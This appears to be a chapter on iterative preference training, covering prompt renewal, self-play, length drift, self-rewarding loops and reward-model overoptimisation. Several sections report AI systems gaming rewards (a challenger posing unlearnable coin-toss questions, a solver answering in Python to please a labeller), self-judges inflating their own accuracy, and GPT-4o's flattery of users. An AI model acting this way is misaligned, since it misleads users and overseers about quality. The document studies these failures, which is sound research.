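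## Renewing the prompts

Choosing responses well only helps if the generator gives different responses to the same prompt, and training makes that rarer. If a generator answers a mathematics question correctly half the time, two independent samples will include one right and one wrong answer in $2\times0.5\times0.5=50\%$ of draws. Once training has raised the success rate to 98%, this falls to $2\times0.98\times0.02\approx4\%$. Drawing eight responses helps, but all eight are correct 85% of the time.

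The other pairs mostly compare two correct answers, so their labels reflect clarity, length or style. Those differences may be worth learning, but they also shrink as the answers become more alike. A question that the generator answers correctly only 2% of the time yields equally few pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, although it may become useful as the model improves.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure how much a model can learn from a prompt by the variance of $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ over pairs of sampled responses. This *preference variance* is at most 0.25. If correct answers always beat wrong ones and equally good answers tie, it is 0.125 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0098 at 98%. The paper proves that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference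 variance. This bound is loose. As the success rate rises from 50% to 98%, pairs of one correct and one wrong answer become 13 times rarer, but the bound falls by a factor of only 2.3.

The theorem also concerns the preferences implied by the generator, whereas the selection method uses a separate reward model. A second theorem connects the two by adding error terms, but these can easily exceed 0.25, so the support for the method comes from experiments. In four comparisons, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. With UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the top 10% of prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 24.8% to 34.3%, while training on the full set raised it to 32.5%.

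### Where new prompts come from

Even with selection, a fixed set eventually has few useful prompts left. One remedy is to have people write harder ones, as Meta did for Llama 3 in areas where the model lagged. In mathematics, Meta drew up a taxonomy of skills and asked people to write prompts for the skills the model lacked. For tool use, annotators moved from single exchanges to tasks with several steps.

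A model can also write the prompts, which costs far less. In the self-rewarding experiments, Yuan and colleagues showed a fixed chat model eight example prompts at a time, six written by people and two by a model, and had it write another. They filtered out prompts that overlapped too much with existing ones, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length. They also tested whether the trained generators could write the prompts instead. All of them wrote novel prompts in 30 trials, but the later ones often went on to answer their own prompts. Yuan and colleagues note that prompts would ideally come from real users.

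Writing all the prompts in advance can limit their variety. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) compared 6,400 questions written before training with questions written one at a time during training by a question writer that was also learning. The questions written in advance were less diverse and led to worse results in arithmetic, even though the instructions for writing them called for a wide range of difficulty.

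### Evolving prompts towards the largest gap

A more targeted approach treats prompt writing as a game between two players, a *creator* that produces prompts and a *solver* that answers them. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, call their version eva, for Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play. Each round works as follows:

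1. The solver, which is the current generator, writes several responses to each prompt, and a fixed reward model scores them.
2. The prompt gets the value $\max_y r(x,y)-\min_y r(x,y)$, the gap between its best and worst responses. This serves as an estimate of *regret*, the amount by which the solver falls short of the best possible answer.
3. The creator draws prompts with probability proportional to this value.
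4. It rewrites them into harder or broader variants.
5. The solver answers the new prompts, and DPO trains it on the best and worst response to each.

Like a minimum margin, this rule overlooks prompts whose responses are all equally poor, because their gap is zero.

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then compared ways to choose the prompts for a second round. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult user queries, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

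| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Old prompts drawn by gap, not rewritten | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Rewritten, drawn uniformly | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Rewritten, favouring low average reward | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Rewritten, favouring high reward variance | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Rewritten, favouring small gaps | 52.3 | 53.8 |
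| Rewritten, favouring large gaps (eva) | 60.1 | 55.4 |

The rewritten prompts worked as well as new human ones. Much of the gain came from the rewriting itself: rewriting uniformly drawn prompts added 5.9 points on Arena-Hard, and choosing prompts by the gap rule added another 2.6. Each Arena-Hard figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is uncertain whether the gap rule is better than uniform drawing. Its advantage over favouring small gaps is much clearer. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests more general requests, eva gained almost nothing. An online version of eva, which defines the gap as the best response's score minus the average score, raised the Arena-Hard win rate under another training method from 52.6% to 62.4%.

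Reward variance did much worse than the gap, which is surprising because both measure spread. One plausible reason is that variance grows with the square of the gap. A prompt with three times the gap of another gets three times the weight under eva's rule but about nine times under the variance rule, so a few extreme scores can dominate the batch. Guo and colleagues' preference variance limits the effect of extreme scores through the function $\sigma$. In six comparisons, selection by preference variance beat selection by reward gap by 1 to 2 points in raw win rate.

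### What a spread of scores can mean

Scores for responses to the same prompt can vary because the task is hard and the generator only sometimes succeeds. Developers want prompts like this. Scores can also vary because the prompt is ambiguous. If half the responses to "How far is it from Paris to Berlin?" give the distance by road and half give the straight-line distance, a labeller who has the road in mind will mark the straight-line answers wrong. Training on these labels teaches the generator that labeller's guess about what the user meant.

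The third possibility is a noisy labeller. If its errors are independent of quality, the variance of the scores is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error}).$$

When scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores of equally good responses have a variance of 0.25, the same as if a perfect labeller had scored half the responses 0 and half 1. The gap between the best and worst scores is also unreliable. With eight equally good responses and normally distributed errors of this size, noise alone produces an expected gap of 1.4.

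A developer can detect random noise by scoring the same responses again with a different reward model, since the original one would usually repeat its errors exactly. To test for ambiguity, the developer can add a clarifying sentence to the prompt and sample new responses. If the spread in scores disappears, the prompt was unclear rather than difficult.

Selecting prompts by low average reward picks impossible prompts along with hard ones, since both score badly. In the eva experiments, this method scored 0.8 points lower than uniform sampling on Arena-Hard and 1.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

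The ambiguity problem is worse when no reference answers exist. R-Zero, a 2025 method that many later ones build on, trains a challenger to write questions and a solver to answer them. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the challenger's reward for a question peaks when half the solver's answers match the most common one. The question about Paris and Berlin would get the highest reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards questions on which several variants of the solver disagree, but they may disagree because they interpret a question differently.

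Even when programs check the answers, prompt selection often makes little difference. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that estimates which prompts are worth sampling before the generator answers them. The filter significantly beat random selection on two of six models, by 1.7 and 1.0 points, while training on those two took 9 to 14% longer.

### How self-written prompts degrade

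Models that write their own prompts tend to repeat themselves. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes this to a lack of memory between batches, so each batch returns to the model's most likely ideas. Training the model that writes the questions can narrow the range further. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and later rose again, mainly because the questions had become much longer.

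*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds, and that measures of word overlap did not detect it. A check that starts in the third round may therefore come too late. The paper's remedy, randomly blocking part of the vocabulary while the model writes questions, kept about 15 more effective question types in use.

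Asking smaller models for variety doesn't help much. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), such instructions reduced the similarity of open-weight models' output by 11.7%, compared with 28.0% for frontier models. Training improved diversity more than prompting did, but after DPO only 76% of the mathematics problems Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote were solvable.

Prompts can also drift away from what users ask. Over three rounds of eva, the prompts' average complexity rose from 2.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and a growing share were about mathematics and coding. That may partly explain why the method gained so much more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, trained one model as both challenger and solver. After 500 iterations, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional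 ones, and after 1,000, a request for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a model trained through self-play without human language data would eventually stop using standard language.

A challenger may also find prompts that earn a reward without teaching the solver anything. If the reward is highest at a 50% success rate, the challenger can ask for the result of a hidden coin toss, which the solver will guess correctly half the time no matter how long it trains. The same work on software agents calls this a dominant strategy because it succeeds whatever the solver does.

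Models can exploit flaws in the labeller in a similar way. Kuba and colleagues rewarded the challenger when the solver scored badly, and some runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python, whether or not code was useful. They added a quality score to the rewards of both the challenger and the solver, with points for a clear task and a useful answer. This stopped the degeneration but barely changed the final result. The trained model beat the starting model in 40.6% of comparisons with the quality score and 40.1% without it.

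New prompts also stop helping once the labeller can no longer rank the answers. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a challenger to write open-ended tasks on which the solver scored badly, and kept the tasks whose responses had the most varied scores. With a frozen judge, the solver improved for three rounds and then levelled off, even though the tasks kept changing. When they also retrained the judge, the solver improved for all ten rounds and finished 4.4 points higher on open-ended tasks.

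### Deduplication, quotas and human prompts

The simplest check removes near-duplicates. A developer converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The developer then discards a new prompt if the cosine of the angle between its embedding and an existing prompt's embedding exceeds a threshold. For the Llama 3 fine-tuning data, Meta first grouped similar dialogues and sorted each group by quality times difficulty. It then went down each sorted group and kept only dialogues that differed enough from those it had already kept.

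Two prompts can use different words but require the same reasoning, such as finding a train's speed and a cyclist's speed from distance and time. R-Diverse, a recent extension of R-Zero, therefore compares questions by how they are solved. It penalises repetition within a batch and also keeps a memory of earlier rounds (*Questioning the Questions*, 2026). R-Zero penalises repetition only within the current batch, so a challenger can reuse last round's questions without penalty.

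Deduplication doesn't keep the topics balanced, because a thousand distinct algebra problems can all pass. Suppose 10% of prompts concern mathematics and the selection rule gives them twice the weight of others. If each batch consists of variants of the last, the share of mathematics prompts reaches 47% after three rounds and 78% after five. Setting a quota for each topic, and selecting the most informative prompts within it, prevents this. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) uses a softer version, which divides the embedding space into regions and encourages questions in regions that were underrepresented in earlier rounds.

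Developers can limit drift without defining topics by adding new human prompts to every batch. In the same example, if half of each batch is new human prompts and 10% of those are on mathematics, the share of mathematics levels off at 25%. Some drift remains, so developers may also need quotas. Meta's production system for social chat combines several of these rules.

Yu and colleagues tested adding a small share of human-written questions. They gave the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time, from a pool of 1% or 5% of a 232,000-question dataset, and also trained the solver on the pool. A filter kept only medium-difficulty questions, both human-written and model-written. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.7 on nine benchmarks with R-Zero, 55.1 with the 1% pool and 56.7 with the 5% pool. Question length and diversity also stayed stable.

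Part of this gain may come from training the solver on human questions with known answers, rather than from better model-written questions. The filter also contributed, since removing it lowered the mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1. Human questions from each subject tended to help most in that subject.

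## Feedback loops between the model and its labeller

Fresh responses and prompts keep comparisons relevant but don't correct a labeller's consistent bias. If labellers slightly prefer longer answers, training makes the generator's answers longer. The next round's pairs consist of these longer answers, and the labellers again favour the longer one in each pair.

### One bias over three rounds

Suppose the lengths of a generator's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of $s=50$, and labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time when they differ by 50 words. A developer would need about 2,500 such comparisons to detect this bias at two standard errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each extra word adds $b=0.0016$ to the score. Training to the optimum then raises the average length by $bs^2/\beta$, which is 40 words for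 $\beta=0.1$.

What happens after the first round depends on the reference model and on how much the answers vary in length.

| Typical length in words | Reference stays the starting model | Latest model becomes the reference | Latest model becomes the reference, and longer answers vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Round 1 | 240 | 240 | 244 |
| Round 2 | 240 | 280 | 298 |
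| Round 3 | 240 | 320 | 364 |

Every round has the same optimum if the reference is fixed, but each round adds another 40 words if the reference moves. The last column assumes that the standard deviation is always a quarter of the typical length and that, 52% of the time, labellers still choose an answer that is one standard deviation longer, so each round multiplies the length by 1.22.

This drift can't be detected from the labels, because labellers choose the longer answer equally often in every round when the reference moves and the spread stays constant. By the third round, only about 5% of the answers they see have 200 words or fewer, so hardly any pairs could be used to detect that people preferred the old length.

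Let $e_t$ be the excess length after round $t$. In all three cases,

$$e_{t+1}=g\,e_t+c,$$

where $c$ is what the labeller's bias adds each round and $g$, the *gain*, is the factor by which the existing excess carries over. The gain is 0, 1 and 1.22 in the three columns. A gain between 0 and 1 damps the error, which levels off at $c/(1-g)$. At exactly 1 the error grows steadily, and above 1 it grows faster each round. Drift can also stop because the bias runs out, for example if labellers prefer longer answers only up to 300 words.

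### Length growth in iterative DPO

Answers have grown much faster than this in practice. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds with a fixed reward model as labeller. Each round used the latest model as the reference. They compared training with and without a length penalty, which they applied from the second round on.

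| Training by Liu and colleagues | Average length (characters) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Corrected for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 |
| DPO on the first batch only | – | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 |
| Three rounds with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 |

Without the penalty, answers became nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. The raw win rate still rose, because the judge used to compute it also gives longer answers higher scores.

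Some of this growth comes from training on the model's own responses. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B on 60,000 pairs of responses, taken either from UltraFeedback or from the model itself, and labelled both sets with the reward model PairRM. Answers averaged 1,623 characters after training on the UltraFeedback pairs and 2,198 after training on the model's own. Training on its own responses raised the raw win rate by 8.8 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 2.9. Further rounds made the answers even longer.

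Shen and colleagues suspect that self-written responses are part of the cause because they are so similar. The two responses in a pair had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback, which makes them hard to rank. That would fit the earlier result that a fixed habit influences labels most when two responses are nearly tied. The researchers did not test this explanation separately. They found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

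### How length penalties work

Liu and colleagues' penalty adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With their setting of $\alpha=0.02$, a pair's weight at the start of a round falls from one half to 0.27 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and rises to 0.73 if it is 50 tokens shorter. Training to the optimum has the same effect as replacing each score $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$. In the 200-word example, a penalty of 0.0016 per word would cancel the bias exactly.

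In practice nobody knows the right value for the penalty, and a constant penalty applies equally to necessary reasoning steps and padding. The penalised model's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, although the penalty may not be the cause.

AIPO has no explicit length term. It multiplies the reference model's part of the DPO loss by $1+\alpha$, which changes the optimum to

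$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha}\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This change favours responses that the reference model already finds likely. Longer responses usually have a lower total probability, so it works partly as a length penalty. It also concentrates the generator on its most likely responses, and this effect compounds if the reference model is updated each round. AIPO adds an imitation loss on the chosen responses to keep training stable. With AIPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%, with answers averaging 1,977 characters.

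Penalties work only on biases that developers have identified. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to look for others by writing pairs of responses that differ mainly in one stylistic feature. Across the features tested, preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The paper proposes adding training pairs in which the response with the feature is the rejected one.

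### When the reward model learns from the generator

Refreshing the reward model with new human labels should also correct its errors, but the generator's responses then determine what the reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate how a generator should act if training took this influence into account. In a simplified version where the reward model learns true quality $U$ directly, the score of a response gets the correction

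$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

The correction lowers the score of an overrated response, especially when one more training example would change that score a lot. Ordinary training in rounds omits this correction, so the generator exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce them. In the paper's simulations, the generator was especially likely to drift from true quality when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. A larger reward model made the ordinary loop much better aligned.

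Another experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 updates, with a second language model supplying the labels. The corrected version won 440 comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 256, but it had extra information because it used the labeller while choosing responses. A practical version estimates the error from how a score changes when the reward model is retrained. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374.

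### One model as generator and labeller

In self-rewarding training, each update changes both the answers and the labels. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered in a format that suppressed its reasoning and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

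Suppose a fraction $a$ of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction $m$ of the correct ones. The judge then overestimates accuracy by

$$(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a.$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can overestimate its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, and one that is right 84% of the time by at most 16. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 84% and the overestimate was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model was already right 89% of the time, it did not overestimate its accuracy.

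The inflation came from the labels and not from DPO itself. When Zhou used the same algorithm but labelled answers by checking them against the solutions, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed relative to accuracy. Length did not cause the inflation either, since the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average.

Language models also tend to favour their own answers over those of others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, compares judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and finds this bias in most pairings of a judge and a generator from the same family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports it in reasoning models. According to *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), rewording the answers reduces the bias but cannot eliminate it, because a judge still recognises opinions it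 shares.

When a model judges two responses that it wrote itself, a bias toward its own work favours neither one. The bias matters when the responses come from different sources, for example when developers add responses from another model. Beliefs shared by the generator and the judge can affect every pair, because a model that makes a mistake when writing is likely to accept the same mistake when judging.

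### What the theory of self-rewarding training proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a form of self-rewarding training converges. In their model, the score of a response is its log-probability under the current generator, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and the latest model becomes the reference each round. By the formula for the optimum, an exact update is then

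$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 11. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, a single round raises the first answer's share to 90%, whether or not it is correct.

The theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With $n$ pairs in each of $T$ rounds, this share is, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

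$$B\,\Big(1+\sqrt{c\,\kappa_0}\;q^{(T-1)/2}\Big),\qquad\text{where}\quad B=\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{nc}}\quad\text{and}\quad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average over prompts of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the starting model assigns to its most likely response. A model that spreads its probability over many responses has a large $\kappa_0$. The term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues interpret as recovery from a poor start.

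The proof assumes that the model class contains the optimum of the training objective and that the penalty weight is small. It also assumes that, for every prompt in every round, the most likely response has a probability of at least $c$ and a log-probability at least $\gamma$ higher than that of the second most likely response.

These assumptions weaken the result considerably. The minimum $c$ also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays constant, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also weak for long answers. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with 90% probability, then $c$ is at most 0.00003, and the bound is uninformative until $n$ is well above 37,000.

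The theorem's main limitation is that it guarantees confidence, not quality. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models labelled responses using written grading criteria rather than log-probabilities, so the theorem does not directly explain their gains.

### Limiting self-confirmation

One safeguard is to give unstable labels less weight. *CREAM* (2024) compares how different reward models rank the same responses and moves a label towards an even split when they disagree. A label softened to 70:30 gives 40% of the average push of a fully certain one, by the earlier formula for DPO.

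Such checks catch random errors but not shared ones. If two versions of a model both favour long answers, they agree on the label, and it keeps its full weight. In Zhou's experiment, judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although the training used neither family. Requiring judges from all three families to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44% before training.

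Training the judge separately can help when a model's ability to grade answers falls behind its ability to write them, as the J-Zero experiments showed. Meta-Rewarding, a method that Shen and colleagues compare with their own, has the model grade its own judgments as well as its answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 39.4%, against 34.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. The labels still come from a single model, so an error in how it grades judgments can persist.

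Researchers can also make a judge solve the problem before it uses the proposed answer. Zhou's judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, compared with 71.9% when it was only prompted to recompute. The judge had an advantage because it could solve about 93% of the problems that the generator had answered wrongly. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for most questions of tone or helpfulness.

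Labels for those questions have to come from outside the loop, but an outside labeller is not always better. In the AIPO experiments, Mistral-7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.0% when trained on its own labels, 20.5% with labels from the larger Mixtral model, and 23.9% with labels from PairRM.

### Do traits grow when models train on their own outputs?

A loop could also strengthen a model's personality. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this by giving models one of seven traits and training each new model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares and general misalignment (created with risky financial advice).

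GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each trait showed in answers to 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. The 15-point threshold was meant to stay above the noise in the scoring.

| Training in each cycle | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
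| Fine-tuning on generated documents | Initial model | 12 amplifications in 270 runs |
| DPO | Previous cycle's model | Reliable amplification of some traits |
| DPO | Initial model | Little or no amplification |

The few cases of amplification under supervised fine-tuning were fragile. The lucky trait grew when the first dataset had 24 examples but faded almost to nothing when it had 26. Across 170 attempts to repeat such cases with new random seeds, amplification occurred in 43 that reused the first model with the trait, but in only one that trained that model afresh. With enough data, a trait could persist for at least 20 cycles without growing. Amplified models also tended to become incoherent, and one with the lucky trait eventually answered almost entirely in emojis.

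For DPO, Roe and colleagues took the chosen responses from the latest model and the rejected responses from the initial model. When training continued from cycle to cycle, bliss and luck increased strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Most of these models still received high coherence scores, although sentences became much shorter. Amplification also occurred when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back.

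When each cycle restarted from the initial model, DPO amplified a trait only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the increase stopped after the second cycle. This result resembles the length example, where the drift stopped if the reference model stayed fixed. Restarting also reset the reference model, so the experiments do not show which change prevented the growth.

The main limitation is that no labeller compared the responses. The setup always marked the newest model's outputs as chosen, so the results show what happens if preferences consistently favour a trait, but not how often real labellers would favour it. The DPO runs also used a 4-billion-parameter model and mostly 40 to 160 pairs per cycle.

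### People as labellers

Users can supply that consistent preference. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

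Tests before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. That response was not an independent check, because the model had been trained to win approval.

The incident shows a bias passing from ratings into a model, but it does not show the bias growing over several rounds, because OpenAI reversed the update within days. OpenAI also changed several things at once and did not publish how much each contributed. It has since added sycophancy tests and made behavioural problems such as deception grounds for blocking a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight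 to long-term satisfaction.

### When outputs change what users prefer

Long-term satisfaction is a poor guide if the model also changes what people want. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this with a distribution of outputs $p_t$ and a list of numbers $w_t$ that describes users' preferences. Each round works as follows:

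1. Users see several outputs from the current model and choose one. The probability of choosing output $x$ is proportional to $e^{s\,w_t^\top f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ describes its features and $s$ is how consistently users follow their preferences.
2. Developers train the next model on a mixture with a share $\eta$ of chosen outputs and a share $1-\eta$ of fixed outside data.
3. Preferences move towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

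$$w_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,w_t+\lambda\,\bar f(p_{t+1}).$$

Without outside data, any kind of output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and users' preferences eventually takes over. If preferences were fixed, the kind users liked best would take over, but when preferences adapt, the result can depend on the starting point. Users then end up preferring whatever the model gives them.

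Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough outside data, every starting point leads to the same stable mixture. The guarantee is extremely conservative. At $s=1$, where users choose the best possible output over the worst one 88% of the time, it requires the share of chosen outputs to stay below 0.3%. At $s=5$, the value used in the experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion.

In practice, far less outside data was enough. An image generator began by producing ten categories equally often. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% of its images were aeroplanes after 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% outside data, all ten categories stayed near their original shares in both cases. With 50%, four categories that users did not initially prefer fell from about 10% each to between 6% and 8%. Weighting the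 outside data towards those four kept each above 8%, even though outside data made up only a third of the mixture.

No people took part, and preferences adapted slowly ($\lambda=0.01$). After 20 rounds, the initial preference still had a weight of 82%, so repeated selection explains most of the takeover in these runs. The runs don't show whether real users' preferences would adapt enough to change the outcome.

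Outside data reduce the loop's gain. If selection and training together multiply a small error by 1.5 each round, and half the data come from outside, the gain is $0.5\times1.5=0.75$ and the error fades. If only a fifth come from outside, the gain is $0.8\times1.5=1.2$ and the error grows. For preference training, outside data could be human-written answers or comparisons collected before people had used the model. The model may already have influenced new ratings from its regular users.

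## What to carry over: old data, reward models and weights

Old comparisons can serve as outside data too. People made the first ones before the loop had changed the model, so they don't contain any bias that the loop introduced later. However, they compare responses that the generator has mostly stopped giving. After each round, a developer has to decide how much to keep of the preference pairs from all rounds so far, the reward models trained on them, and the weights (parameters) of the earlier generators.

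Suppose each round adds 1,000 pairs. In round four, the developer can replace the old data and train on the newest 1,000, append and train on all 4,000, or sample 250 from each round. Appending takes more compute each round. Over ten rounds, with one pass over the available pairs per round, reward model training processes 55,000 pairs under appending and 10,000 under replacement.

To score responses, the developer can use the newest reward model, combine the scores of all the reward models in an ensemble, or average their weights into one model. The next generator can start from the latest generator, the original SFT model, or weights between the two.

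### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human labellers, and its scores counted as the true quality of a response. The generator was Pythia-410M, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning. Each round went as follows:

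1. The current generator wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better one.
2. The researchers trained a small reward model of 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) on pairs from one or more rounds.
3. They trained the generator against the small reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the generator's responses to 2,000 new instructions.

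They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every combination of options. Overoptimisation appears as a gap between the two scores. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Responses had at most 256 tokens, so at that point the generator gave its typical token at least twice the probability the SFT model gave it.

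| What varied | Option | Result for Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Append all rounds | Highest true score, with the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats |
| | Sample equally from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | Latest round only | Much better than round one at high divergence |
| Reward model | Latest, average score or averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
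| Generator's start | SFT model | Least overoptimisation |
| | Between the last start and the latest model | Steady improvement, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover |
| | Latest model | Average true score never above zero in rounds three and four |

With appended data and a restart from the SFT model, the gap between the two scores narrowed each round, and the true score stayed positive even beyond 200 nats. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds.

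Appending did better at least partly because it gave the fourth reward model four times as many pairs. With the total held equal, 250 pairs from each round were only slightly better than 1,000 new ones. The runs that used only the latest pairs and reward model with a restart also had four seeds instead of eight. For a developer, though, the unequal comparison is more relevant, because the old labels cost nothing more and leaving them out saves only some computing time.

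Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whichever options the researchers chose. Average scores partly hid it, so the researchers also put the two models' scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the generator had moved far enough from the SFT model.

More rounds might not remove the rest. A reward model is *performatively stable* if optimising a generator against it and then retraining on the new responses produces the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to such a model under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the generator's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition. If two answers score almost the same, a tiny change in the scores can reverse which one the generator learns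 to give.

### What such small models can show

With small models, researchers can repeat the whole loop many times, which hardly anyone could do with a production model. Wolf and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the generator's size does not affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve. Their broadest findings, that fresh labels reduce overoptimisation and that a damaged generator makes a poor starting point, have plausible causes that do not depend on model size.

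The finer rankings are less likely to hold in other setups. With modestly larger reward models, of 160 million parameters, combining the scores of old and new models nearly caught up with appending by round four. Appending may also help more than usual when each round has only 1,000 pairs, far fewer than Meta's later batches for Llama 2.

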